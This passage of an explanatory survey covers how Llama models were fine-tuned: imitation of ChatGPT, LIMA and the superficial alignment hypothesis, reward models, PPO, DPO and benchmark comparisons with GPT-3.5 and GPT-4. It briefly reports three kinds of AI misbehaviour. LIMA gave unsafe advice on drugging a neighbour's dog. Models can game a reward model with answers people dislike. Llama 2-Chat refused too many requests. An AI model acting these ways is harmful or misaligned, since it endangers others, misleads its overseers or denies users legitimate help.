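To find the cause, they invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model knew nothing about either kind, so if the cause were a general habit of guessing, both should lower accuracy on real places by similar amounts. With 10,000 invented places, accuracy on real ones fell by 10.3 points after training on the invented names and by 2.1 after training on the codes. Mixtures of the two produced drops in between. With a million places, the drops were 39 points for the names and at most four for the codes.

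Kaplan and colleagues explain this as interference. A model stores similar names in similar ways, so training it to connect Bergadena with Greece also makes it slightly more likely to connect Milan with Greece. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that fits this account: after a model learns new facts, it becomes more likely to produce the words in those answers, even in irrelevant contexts. A model could also learn to guess when questions resemble those it was trained on, so the experiment with codes doesn't rule out guessing. But the graded results are hard to explain without interference.

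They could also separate learning the task from learning the facts. When they trained only the attention layers, the model learned to answer in the right format, but it picked up only 1% of the new facts and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones. To teach the model new facts, they added a penalty for moving away from the probabilities it had given after one pass through the known facts. This reduced the loss of accuracy on old facts from 15 points to about two. LoRA did little to prevent this loss, although it had preserved old abilities better than full fine-tuning in tests by Biderman and colleagues.

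These experiments use long lists of isolated facts, unlike the data behind the first LLaMA chatbots, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained the small Qwen model on 15,000 of Alpaca's examples. Its accuracy on known facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%, while the share of its AlpacaEval answers that the judge preferred rose from 38.8% to 50.5%. With the penalty, the final figures were 85.2% and 52.3%. On this evidence, ordinary imitation data slightly reduces a model's factual accuracy, and better training methods can prevent this.

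Fine-tuning is not a dependable way to add knowledge. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) reports up to 80% accuracy on questions similar to a model's specialist training data, but 0% on recalling newly introduced entities with uncommon names.

### Replies to the Berkeley study

Gudibande and colleagues named three things that might have changed their result. ChatGPT's training data may have included some of the test questions, which would make the gap look larger than it is. They also collected their data in simple ways, mostly by taking what people had posted, and trained only on ChatGPT's answers, without reinforcement learning.

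The later experiments by Kang and colleagues show one way in which reinforcement learning differs. They gave Llama 2 a reward of 2 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. If p is the chance of being right, answering is worth

2p − 3(1 − p)

on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.6. As questions became less familiar, the model increasingly declined. When they changed the reward for declining to −3, it guessed instead. Training on copied answers has no equivalent of this reward. It pushes the student towards ChatGPT's text whether or not the student has the knowledge behind it.

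Wang and colleagues partly disagreed in the Tülu study, published two weeks after the Berkeley one. They agreed that existing datasets left a large gap, but thought imitation could achieve a lot if the data covered enough different skills. After training on ShareGPT, their 13-billion-parameter LLaMA gained 7 points on MMLU, 12.5 on GSM8K and 5.5 on HumanEval, but lost nearly 13 on TyDi QA, a test in 11 languages. The Berkeley study, by contrast, had found no gains from a dataset that was mostly ShareGPT.

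Some of the disagreement may come from how the models were tested. On MMLU, Wang and colleagues gave them no solved examples and the Berkeley group gave five, and such examples help an untuned model more than a tuned one. Even in the better results, fine-tuning closes only 27% of the gap with ChatGPT on MMLU, 20% on GSM8K and 9% on HumanEval, so the two groups differ less than the title of the Berkeley paper suggests.

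Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft offered a more ambitious reply in *Orca* (June 2023). They thought that earlier imitators had copied too little from the teacher model, because a bare answer shows very little of how to reach it. So they instructed ChatGPT and GPT-4 to explain their answers step by step, and fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about five million explained answers from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4. The resulting model more than doubled Vicuna's score on the reasoning tasks of Big-Bench Hard and matched ChatGPT there. It remained a little behind ChatGPT on academic and professional exams, and well behind GPT-4.

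Orca shows that imitation can improve more than style. This contradicts the Berkeley study less than it seems to, because Orca was trained on six million examples, over a hundred times as many as Alpaca, and Gudibande and colleagues had said that broad imitation would need an enormous dataset. Orca's requests also came from the Flan collection, which is full of exam-like tasks, so it was trained on the kind of question it later did well on. Copying a teacher model's working became far more important once models wrote out long reasoning traces.

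### Beating a proprietary model at one job

Narrow imitation worked better than broad imitation in the Berkeley study, and companies that fine-tune Llama models often want only one job done. The largest comparison of this kind comes from Predibase, a company that sells fine-tuning tools. In *LoRA Land*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned ten small base models separately on each of 31 tasks, producing 310 models. They used QLoRA with rank 8 on a single 24 GB card. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters averaged 0.252 on a scale from 0 to 1 before fine-tuning and 0.696 afterwards, compared with 0.661 for GPT-4, so fine-tuning closed 109% of the average gap. The tuned Llama models beat GPT-4 on 21 of the 31 tasks.

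These are 31 separate models, each good at one thing. On broader tests, GPT-4 still far outscored the best fine-tuned model of any family, with 82.9% against 43.3% on HumanEval and 77.4% against 58.9% on MMLU.

Zhao and colleagues also chose not to look for good prompts. They gave every model a bare instruction with at most one solved example, and this hurt GPT-4 badly. It scored 37.3% on GSM8K, well below the best tuned model's 56.9%, yet it had scored 92.5% for Wang and colleagues, who gave it eight worked examples. On sorting Reuters news articles by topic, GPT-4 scored 0.014, which must mostly reflect unfamiliarity with the labels. (To save money, the team also used only the first 1,000 examples of the larger test sets.)

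More recent wins come from hospitals, which have an extra reason to run their own models because patients' records are confidential. In *MedSlice*, Davis, Sounack and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to extract two sections from cancer doctors' notes, the recent history and the assessment with its plan. Training on 487 notes took an hour on one A100 GPU. They measured the results with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and extra text. The tuned model scored 0.89 on histories and 0.94 on assessments, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 0.78 and 0.79.

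Llama was trained on 487 examples of where the annotators thought a section should begin and end, while GPT-4o was given only a written prompt. Davis and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-4o or test a newer proprietary model. Llama's scores fell to 0.82 and 0.87 on 50 notes from another hospital, and the researchers didn't run GPT-4o on those notes.

*Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models* (Liu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test, counting a report as correct only if the model got every requested item right, such as the site and type of a tumour. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 got 90.0% of reports right on average. Within the study's margins, it was no worse than a second human annotator on all four sets of reports, and GPT-4 was no worse on three. This is closer to a draw than a win for Llama. The comparison also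 favoured Llama, because the team had refined the prompts to suit the open models and gave GPT-4 no examples.

Giving the proprietary model a few solved examples in its prompt can remove the difference. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* compares Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted this way, with Google's open-weight Gemma 2, fine-tuned on 500 Japanese clinical notes. Gemma scored 0.906 and Claude 0.875, but the difference was not statistically significant.

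Narrow fine-tuning often teaches a model the conventions of its task. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) describes a tuned Qwen model that beat frontier models, including GPT-5, by 15 to 20 points at sorting documents into 51 subcategories. Fine-tuning improved its choice of main category by 8.7 points and its use of the permitted subcategory names by 29.2. GPT-5 lost points partly because it made up subcategory names. On real documents, the tuned model's lead shrank to 7.4 points.

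Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) saw an even larger effect in *FinLoRA*, using 139 standard labels for figures in company accounts. Fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's score from 2.9% to 75.2%, while the untuned 70-billion-parameter version scored 9.4%. They tested no proprietary model, so their result shows only how much a small model can gain from learning the labels.

Published wins may also overstate how well open models perform in general. *A review for navigating the trade-offs*, which covers clinical and biomedical uses, reports mixed results that depend heavily on the task. In one test, GPT-4o found 88% of the errors researchers had inserted into radiology reports, and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters found 79%.

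The strongest competitor to a fine-tuned Llama is sometimes a small specialized model rather than a proprietary chatbot. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 fine-tuned on 24,525 examples matched but didn't beat much smaller models built for the task. The largest of these had 94 million parameters, less than half as many as Llama's adapter alone. The smaller models finished the test in 30 to 60 seconds, while Llama took more than four hours.

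## How many examples does a chat model need?

The 8-billion-parameter Llama that beat GPT-4o on cancer doctors' notes was fine-tuned on 487 examples. A general chatbot seems to need far more because it has to handle almost any request, and the Alpaca team used 52,000. In May 2023, researchers from Meta and three universities tried to build one with exactly 1,000.

### LIMA

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, using the ordinary instruction-tuning loss and no preference training. The name stands for "Less Is More for Alignment", where alignment means turning a base model into an assistant. Of the examples, 400 were questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 were how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 were stories from a Reddit writing forum, and 50 came from the SuperNI dataset. The team wrote the other 200.

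LIMA's training set was meant to pair varied requests with answers that all read like the work of one helpful assistant. Its Stack Exchange examples use only top answers with a score of at least 10, excluding any that were short, used the first person or referred to other answers. The training examples are long, totaling about 750,000 tokens. Alpaca's data has 52 times as many examples but only about six times as many tokens.

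Developers usually decide when to stop training by watching the loss on text held out from training. Here that loss got worse while the answers got better, so the team judged answers to 50 held-out requests and picked a version saved between the fifth and tenth passes through the data.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 requests with those of other chatbots, including Google's Bard:

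| Opponent | LIMA's answer equal or preferred | Opponent's answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% | 57% |
| Claude | 46% | 54% |
| Bard | 58% | 42% |
| text-davinci-003 | 65% | 35% |

Workers rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%. When GPT-4 was the judge, it chose LIMA's answer over its own 19% of the time.

LIMA also beat a LLaMA of the same size that the team had trained on Alpaca's data. The test may have favoured LIMA, though, because some of the authors wrote training examples and others wrote most of the test requests, and Zhou and colleagues admit that the two groups had been in contact and shared some assumptions. They checked 50 answers by hand, 43 of them to requests that resembled a training example in form, and rated half of the 50 excellent and six as failures. On 20 requests unlike anything in the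 training data, nine answers were excellent and four failed, so LIMA had not simply memorised a few kinds of reply.

LIMA was less reliable at refusing harmful requests. Only 13 training examples showed the assistant refusing one, and LIMA gave unsafe answers to four of ten malicious requests. When a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. The team also warned that an unlucky random draw during generation or a hostile prompt could produce a weak answer, and that such careful examples take too much effort to write on a large scale.

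### Diversity, quality and quantity

To find out why so few examples were enough, Zhou and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different sets of 2,000 examples and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. The model scored higher when trained on filtered Stack Exchange data, which has varied questions, than on wikiHow data, which has only how-to questions, though the team acknowledged that the two sites differ in other ways too. Filtering Stack Exchange for quality raised the grade by about half a point. Using up to 16 times as many filtered examples from the same source made no difference.

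A few examples of a missing skill could help a lot. LIMA's training data had no conversations with follow-up questions, and in six of ten test conversations the model failed to follow a request within three exchanges. After the team added 30 dialogues and retrained it from the base model, the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 of 42 replies to 1 of 46.

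Later experiments support the result on variety better than the one on careful curation. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models under the same conditions, including some based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset. Random samples of Alpaca and another machine-written dataset generally improved benchmark scores, while LIMA's hand-picked examples brought no substantial gain. Most of those benchmarks have fixed answers, so this doesn't contradict LIMA's own results, which were based on judges' preferences. The best predictor of a dataset's success was how high a probability the base model already assigned to its text.

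Choosing examples automatically is also difficult, and some methods do worse than random choice. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested several methods by picking 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks from a pool of 5.8 million and training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on them. A random choice, balanced across sources, gave an average score of 41.1, while choosing the examples the model predicted least well gave 30.4. The best method, which used the model's internal representations to find the examples most similar to a few samples of the target task, gave 50.5. On GSM8K it scored 33.9%, about twice as much as random choice. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) also reports that random choice often beats picking examples by difficulty, and that half of a dataset usually works about as well as all of it. An example's value therefore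 depends mostly on whether it covers what the model will have to do.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues generalized from LIMA to the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that nearly all of a model's knowledge and abilities come from pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". The subdistribution here is the style of a helpful assistant, one of the styles of text in the pretraining data.

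People have used the hypothesis to make two claims. The weak form is that a base model needs only a few examples to learn the format and manner of an assistant. The strong form is that post-training adds no capability, however many examples it uses. LIMA is good evidence for the weak form, and so is the Berkeley finding that imitation models pick up ChatGPT's style quickly. Neither tests the strong form well, because people's preferences on everyday requests are a poor measure of capability.

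If format is all a base model lacks, a good prompt should be able to supply it without training. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* with a method called URIAL, which puts some general rules and three example conversations, about 1,000 tokens in all, before every request. The example answers restate the question, use a numbered list where it suits and end with a summary. On a five-point scale, mostly graded by GPT-4, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model scored 3.33 with a plain template and 4.74 with URIAL. Meta's chat version scored 4.67 and ChatGPT 4.75.

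"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" compared answers from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, token by token, with what the base model would have written next. The base model's first choice was the same at 77.7% of positions. Most of the larger differences were in words like "However" and "Thank", and few were in words that carried facts. But the base model was always continuing the chat model's text, which had already set the approach to the question, and even one different token can change everything after it.

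Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, repeated the comparison on MT-Bench, where the grades are out of ten:

| Base model | URIAL, first answer | URIAL, follow-up | Meta's tuned version, first answer | Meta's tuned version, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 4.65 | 8.29 | 7.42 |
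| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |

URIAL came close to Meta's tuning for Llama 2 but fell well behind for Llama 3, especially on follow-ups. This is partly because the three conversations in its prompt each stop after one answer. With two-part conversations instead, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 improved from 5.31 to 6.44 on follow-ups, much as LIMA had improved with 30 dialogues.

Zhao and colleagues also tested which parts of the examples matter. Keeping only the answers and removing the questions barely lowered the same Llama 3.1's first-answer grade, from 6.95 to 6.83. They also found that prompting and fine-tuning with the same small number of good examples worked almost equally well for first answers. These results fit the weak form, as long as the examples show each format the model will need.

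### Examples of style and examples of a task

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx tested the strong form more directly in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024). They trained one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K math problems with worked solutions. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems, and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their answers to those problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy's 0.24% of the time. A preference test like the one in *LIMA* could therefore favor a model that is much worse at math.

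They then varied the number of examples. In mathematics, coding, following instructions and questions that take several steps, scores rose roughly according to a power law,

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is the score, D is the number of examples and b depends on the model and task. If b were 4, for instance, 16 times as many examples would double the score. Zhou and colleagues had seen no improvement from the same increase, but they were measuring ChatGPT's opinion of how helpful the answers were, while Raghavendra and colleagues were counting correct ones.

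GPT-4o also sorted the models' wrong answers by type. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, whereas reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training data grew. That supports the weak form and counts against the strong one. But training on GSM8K may have made the models more reliable at something they could already do sometimes, so the result doesn't prove that they gained a new ability.

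Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of Meta's tuning of Llama 2 was superficial. They kept the base model frozen except for its output layer, which turns the model's internal result into probabilities for the next token, and trained that layer to imitate the chat version. The adjusted model can choose different words but can't process the question differently. The table shows GSM8K scores for the 13-billion-parameter model:

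| Version | GSM8K | Share of gap with chat version closed |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 6.6% | |
| Trained on LIMA's examples | 11.4% | 19% |
| Prompted with URIAL | 17.7% | 43% |
| New output layer | 22.6% | 62% |
| Meta's chat version | 32.4% | 100% |

The new output layer also stopped the model from giving toxic or unsafe answers, so refusing seems to be largely a matter of style. In mathematics, it made the model work step by step, but the model didn't always reach the right result. When asked for the total price of some pastries, the adjusted model correctly calculated the individual costs as $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The chat version got the correct total, $694.

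### How much information does post-training add?

An output layer is only one possible definition of "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a more general one, the length of the shortest program that gets a given model to a given score:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length of P : the score of P on task T, using model θ, is at least δ }

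The program P can contain a prompt, training examples or an adapter, all compressed. Nobody can calculate its minimum size, but any program that works gives an upper limit. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the GSM8K score of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model from below 30% to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%.

On this definition, needing more examples to reach higher scores doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the hypothesis isn't about reaching the best possible score. But one of their results fits poorly with the strong form. Their best programs got the base version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, to only 58.4% on GSM8K, and the best one needed about 6 gigabytes, while the post-trained version reached 82.8%. Its post-training had included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of the difference.

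Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is the hardest case, because it greatly improves performance in mathematics without supplying solutions to copy. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, this raised the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, from 46.2% to 57.5%, close to the trained model's 59.3%. With a Qwen model, the substitutions affected only about 4% of tokens. Using the base model's own most likely token at those points helped much less, so the training had changed a small number of important tokens.

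Some base models need even less help. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, made a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 start every answer with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". Its MATH-500 score rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. Part of the gain probably comes from mid-training, a late stage of Olmo's pretraining in which "Okay" opened 83% of the machine-written reasoning examples. When the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" in a smaller version of the mid-training data and retrained the model, "Chicken" became an effective opening too. But "Okay" already helped before mid-training, so that stage can't be the whole reason.

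So developers now include in pretraining some of the data they once saved for post-training. The strong form therefore seems more accurate for a recent base model than it would have been for LLaMA, which came out before such data was common in pretraining.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) says it is still disputed whether reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model's abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got right only after such training. The base model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts. However, longer training sometimes modestly improved reasoning itself.

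The weak form of the claim is consistent with these tests, but the strong form is consistent only if a model counts as having a capability when it succeeds once in many attempts. That definition doesn't help a user who asks a question once and needs the right answer the first time. Ivison and colleagues also note that widely used chat models typically train on hundreds of thousands to millions of examples, which suggests that developers don't consider 1,000 enough.

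## When did Llama models reach the level of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4?

Meta trained its own chat models on far more than LIMA's 1,000 examples. The first, Llama 2-Chat, came out in July 2023 and roughly tied with ChatGPT when people judged everyday conversations. Llama models took longer to catch up on tests of knowledge, mathematics and code, passing GPT-3.5 on most of them between April and July 2024 and GPT-4 in July 2024. Better base models account for most of that progress.

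### Llama 2-Chat

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report that they started fine-tuning with public instruction data but got better results when they replaced millions of those examples with a few thousand careful ones from paid annotators. They stopped collecting examples at 27,540. When they compared 180 of the human answers with answers from the tuned model, the model's were often as good, so they moved the annotators from writing answers to comparing them.

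The annotators made about 1.4 million comparisons. Each time, an annotator wrote a request, received answers from two versions of the model, picked the better one and said how much better it was on a four-point scale. Meta used the results to train two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two aims can conflict. For each comparison, training lowered the loss

L = −log σ(r_c − r_r − m)

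where r_c and r_r are the reward model's scores for the chosen and the rejected answer, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference into a probability. The margin m is larger when the annotator had a strong preference. If the scores are 1.5 and 0.5 and the margin is zero, the loss is 0.31. With a margin of 1 it is 0.69, so training pushes the two scores further apart.

The helpfulness model agreed with the annotators on 63% of new comparisons, while GPT-4 agreed on 59%. The helpfulness model agreed 81% of the time when the annotator had called one answer significantly better, but only 55% when the difference was negligible.

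Meta used the reward models in two ways. In rejection sampling, the chat model writes several answers to a request, the reward model picks the best, and the chat model trains on that answer as if a person had written it. The other way was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the weights to raise

R = r − β × D

where r is the reward model's score, D measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and β sets the penalty for drifting. Without the penalty, a model can learn to write answers that the reward model scores highly and people dislike.

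The team trained the chat model in five rounds, using only rejection sampling at first and adding PPO at the end. It collected new comparisons every week, because a reward model becomes less accurate as the chat model's answers change. The third version got worse at writing rhyming poems after training only on the second version's answers, and the team fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated answers for rejection sampling. The smaller models trained on those answers, so they are partly imitation models of a larger Llama.

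In Meta's human evaluation, three raters compared the models' answers to each of about 4,000 requests. The largest Llama 2-Chat won 36% of its comparisons with the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Excluding ties, it won 53%. When GPT-4 judged answers to a different set of requests, Llama 2-Chat's win rate was more than 60%.

But Meta's test included no coding or reasoning requests, and Vicuna had trailed GPT-3.5 most in mathematics. The raters also judged only the last answer in each conversation, and they often disagreed, especially when models were as close as these two. The result is good evidence of parity in ordinary conversation, but not on harder tasks.

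Before any fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 68.9% on MMLU, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5. On HumanEval, it scored 29.9% and GPT-3.5 scored 48.1%. On GSM8K, Llama 2 scored 56.8% and GPT-3.5 scored 57.1% in OpenAI's early tests, but ChatGPT scored 76.0% when Wang and colleagues gave it eight worked examples.

### Preference training without a reward model

PPO is difficult to run because it needs a separate reward model and the chat model has to keep generating new answers during training. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to pursue the same goal with a fixed set of comparisons and no reward model.

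They started from the same objective, the reward minus a penalty for drifting. Mathematically, the model that does best on it gives each answer y to a request x the probability

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the model before preference training. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and calculating it would mean summing over every possible answer. Solving for the reward gives

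r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

A comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same request, so they share the same Z(x), and it cancels out. Putting the rest into the loss for a reward model, without the margin, gives the DPO loss:

L = −log σ(β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The language model now doubles as the reward model. Its reward for an answer reflects how much more likely it has become to write that answer than it was before.

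At the start of training, π and π_ref are the same model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer 100 times as likely and the rejected one a hundredth as likely. The difference in the brackets is then 0.1 × (4.61 + 4.61) = 0.92, and the loss falls to 0.34. The pair's influence on the weights also falls, from 0.5 to 0.28, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still puts in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

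They tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters, where it did at least as well as PPO.

### One base model, two chat versions

Ivison and colleagues then used DPO on a 70-billion-parameter model. They had already fine-tuned Llama 2 on their 326,000 examples to make Tülu 2. They now trained it for three passes on UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons, which took about a week on a 512-core machine with Google's TPU chips. Meta's chat version started from the same base model, so any difference between them comes from post-training:

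| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Big-Bench Hard | HumanEval, ten attempts | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 60.9 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 52.1 | 94.5 |
| Tülu 2 70B | 67.3 | 73.0 | 68.4 | 68.5 | 86.6 |
| Tülu 2 70B with DPO | 67.8 | 71.5 | 66.0 | 68.9 | 95.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 67.9 | 76.0 | 66.1 | 88.4 | 83.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 65.7 | 76.5 | 70.8 | 88.0 | 91.8 |
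| GPT-4, June 2023 | 81.4 | 95.0 | 89.1 | 87.0 | 91.2 |

Tülu 2 beat Meta's Llama 2-Chat by 6 to 19 points on the four tests with fixed answers. It matched GPT-3.5 on knowledge, came close on mathematics and was about 20 points behind on code. Llama 2-Chat scored far below GPT-4 on all four tests but above it on AlpacaEval, so by then AlpacaEval could no longer rank the best models sensibly.

DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate of the largest Tülu 2 model by 8.5 points and barely changed its knowledge and coding scores. But it lowered the model's score on TyDi QA, a test in 11 languages, from 53.6 to 35.8. Some of the AlpacaEval gain may come from longer answers, since DPO made the smallest model's answers 15% longer.

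Ivison and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on the data mixture from the first Tülu, which makes it possible to separate the effect of a better base model from that of better data:

| Base model and data | MMLU | GSM8K | Big-Bench Hard | HumanEval, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B, first mixture | 59.2 | 59.0 | 54.4 | 49.4 |
| Llama 2 70B, first mixture | 67.3 | 74.5 | 67.5 | 65.4 |
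| Llama 2 70B, second mixture | 67.3 | 73.0 | 68.4 | 68.5 |

Replacing LLaMA with Llama 2 added 13 points on average, while replacing the data added less than one. The new data helped smaller models more, raising the average score on a wider set of tests by 13% at 7 billion parameters and 1% at 70 billion. These results agree with the 2023 comparison of base models fine-tuned with the same recipe.

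### Llama 3

Meta (2024) announced Llama 3 on 18 April 2024, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Its training text included four times as much code as Llama 2's. Meta selected good text using classifiers trained on examples that Llama 2 had labelled. As with the first LLaMA, Meta trained the smaller model on far more text than the usual rule recommends for its size, and the model was still improving at 15 trillion tokens.

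Microsoft's *Meta-Llama-3-8B* lists MMLU scores for the base models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 79.5%, compared with 69.7% for the Llama 2 of the same size, and the 8-billion Llama 3 scored 66.6%, compared with 45.7% for the 7-billion Llama 2. GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%. The larger Llama 3 therefore beat GPT-3.5 by 9.5 points on this test before any fine-tuning.

Meta's post-training combined instruction tuning, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO. Meta reported that preference training greatly improved reasoning and coding. It attributed the gains to the model learning from comparisons to select the right reasoning, which it could already sometimes produce.

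Interconnects' *Llama 3* called the new base models an incremental step but said the chat versions looked much better than Llama 2-Chat, which had refused too many requests. Meta had people compare the larger chat model with GPT-3.5 and two other models on 1,800 requests that its modelling teams were not allowed to see. This time the requests included coding and reasoning, and Meta reported that its model performed strongly.

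Llama 3 also did well with the public, ranking fifth in Chatbot Arena a day after its release, according to Virtualization Review (2024). In *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024), LMSYS analysed its English-language contests with five leading models. Excluding ties, Llama 3 70B won 51.3% of its contests against Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, 50.1% against Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and between 47.7% and 50.7% against three versions of GPT-4, all newer than the original.

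Llama 3 had caught up with GPT-4 in casual English conversation but not on hard requests. LMSYS had GPT-4 Turbo check each request against seven criteria, such as whether it needed specialist knowledge or several steps of reasoning. As requests met more of the criteria, Llama 3's win rate dropped from about 50% to about 40%. It won around 60% of the time on open-ended creative requests. Its answers were friendlier than its rivals' and used more exclamation marks, and these traits were slightly more common in the contests it won. Repeated requests and very active voters made almost no difference to the results.

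Epoch AI's *Llama 3-70B* reports a similar result on an index that combines many benchmarks. The model scores 121, compared with 106 for a Llama 2 model and 126 for the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, so one generation closed three quarters of the gap between those two models on this index.

### Llama 3.1 405B

In July 2024 Meta released a model with 405 billion parameters, pretrained with almost 50 times as much computing as the largest Llama 2. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama team, attributes the improvement over earlier generations mainly to better, more varied data and larger-scale training.

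Post-training consisted of several rounds of instruction tuning and DPO, without PPO. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, reports that Meta found DPO needed less compute than PPO for large models and performed better. Models generated most of the training data. For each prompt from an annotator, the latest chat model usually produced 10 to 30 answers, and a reward model chose the best.

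Meta ran into a limit of this approach when it trained the largest model on its own coding answers. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter models improved a lot by learning from a larger model, but the 405-billion one had no larger Llama to learn from, and its own answers didn't help and sometimes made it worse. Meta solved this by having Llama write programming problems, solutions and tests, and then running the tests. If a solution failed, Llama was given the error messages and tried again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. Meta kept only the conversations that ended with working code, about a million in total.

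The table gives Meta's results for its chat versions. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, MATH has competition problems, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. IFEval checks whether a model follows exact instructions, such as writing three paragraphs.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4, January 2024 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69.4 | 83.6 | 87.3 | 70.7 | 85.1 | 89.1 |
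| MMLU-Pro | 48.3 | 66.4 | 73.3 | 49.2 | 64.8 | 74.0 |
| GSM8K | 84.5 | 95.1 | 96.8 | 81.6 | 94.2 | 96.1 |
| MATH | 51.9 | 68.0 | 73.8 | 43.1 | 64.5 | 76.6 |
| HumanEval | 72.6 | 80.5 | 89.0 | 68.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 |
| GPQA | 32.8 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 30.8 | 41.4 | 53.6 |
| IFEval | 80.4 | 87.5 | 88.6 | 69.9 | 84.3 | 85.6 |

Across all 16 tests, the largest Llama beat GPT-4 on 14, tied on one and lost on one, which tested finding facts hidden in a long text. It beat GPT-4o, OpenAI's newest flagship, on nine. The 70-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4 on ten. Even the smallest model beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on eight of the 13 tests that both took.

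GPT-4 had improved since its release in March 2023, when OpenAI reported scores of 86.4% on MMLU, 92.0% on GSM8K and 67.0% on HumanEval. Sixteen months after that release, the 405-billion-parameter Llama passed all three scores, and the 70-billion-parameter one passed those on GSM8K and HumanEval.

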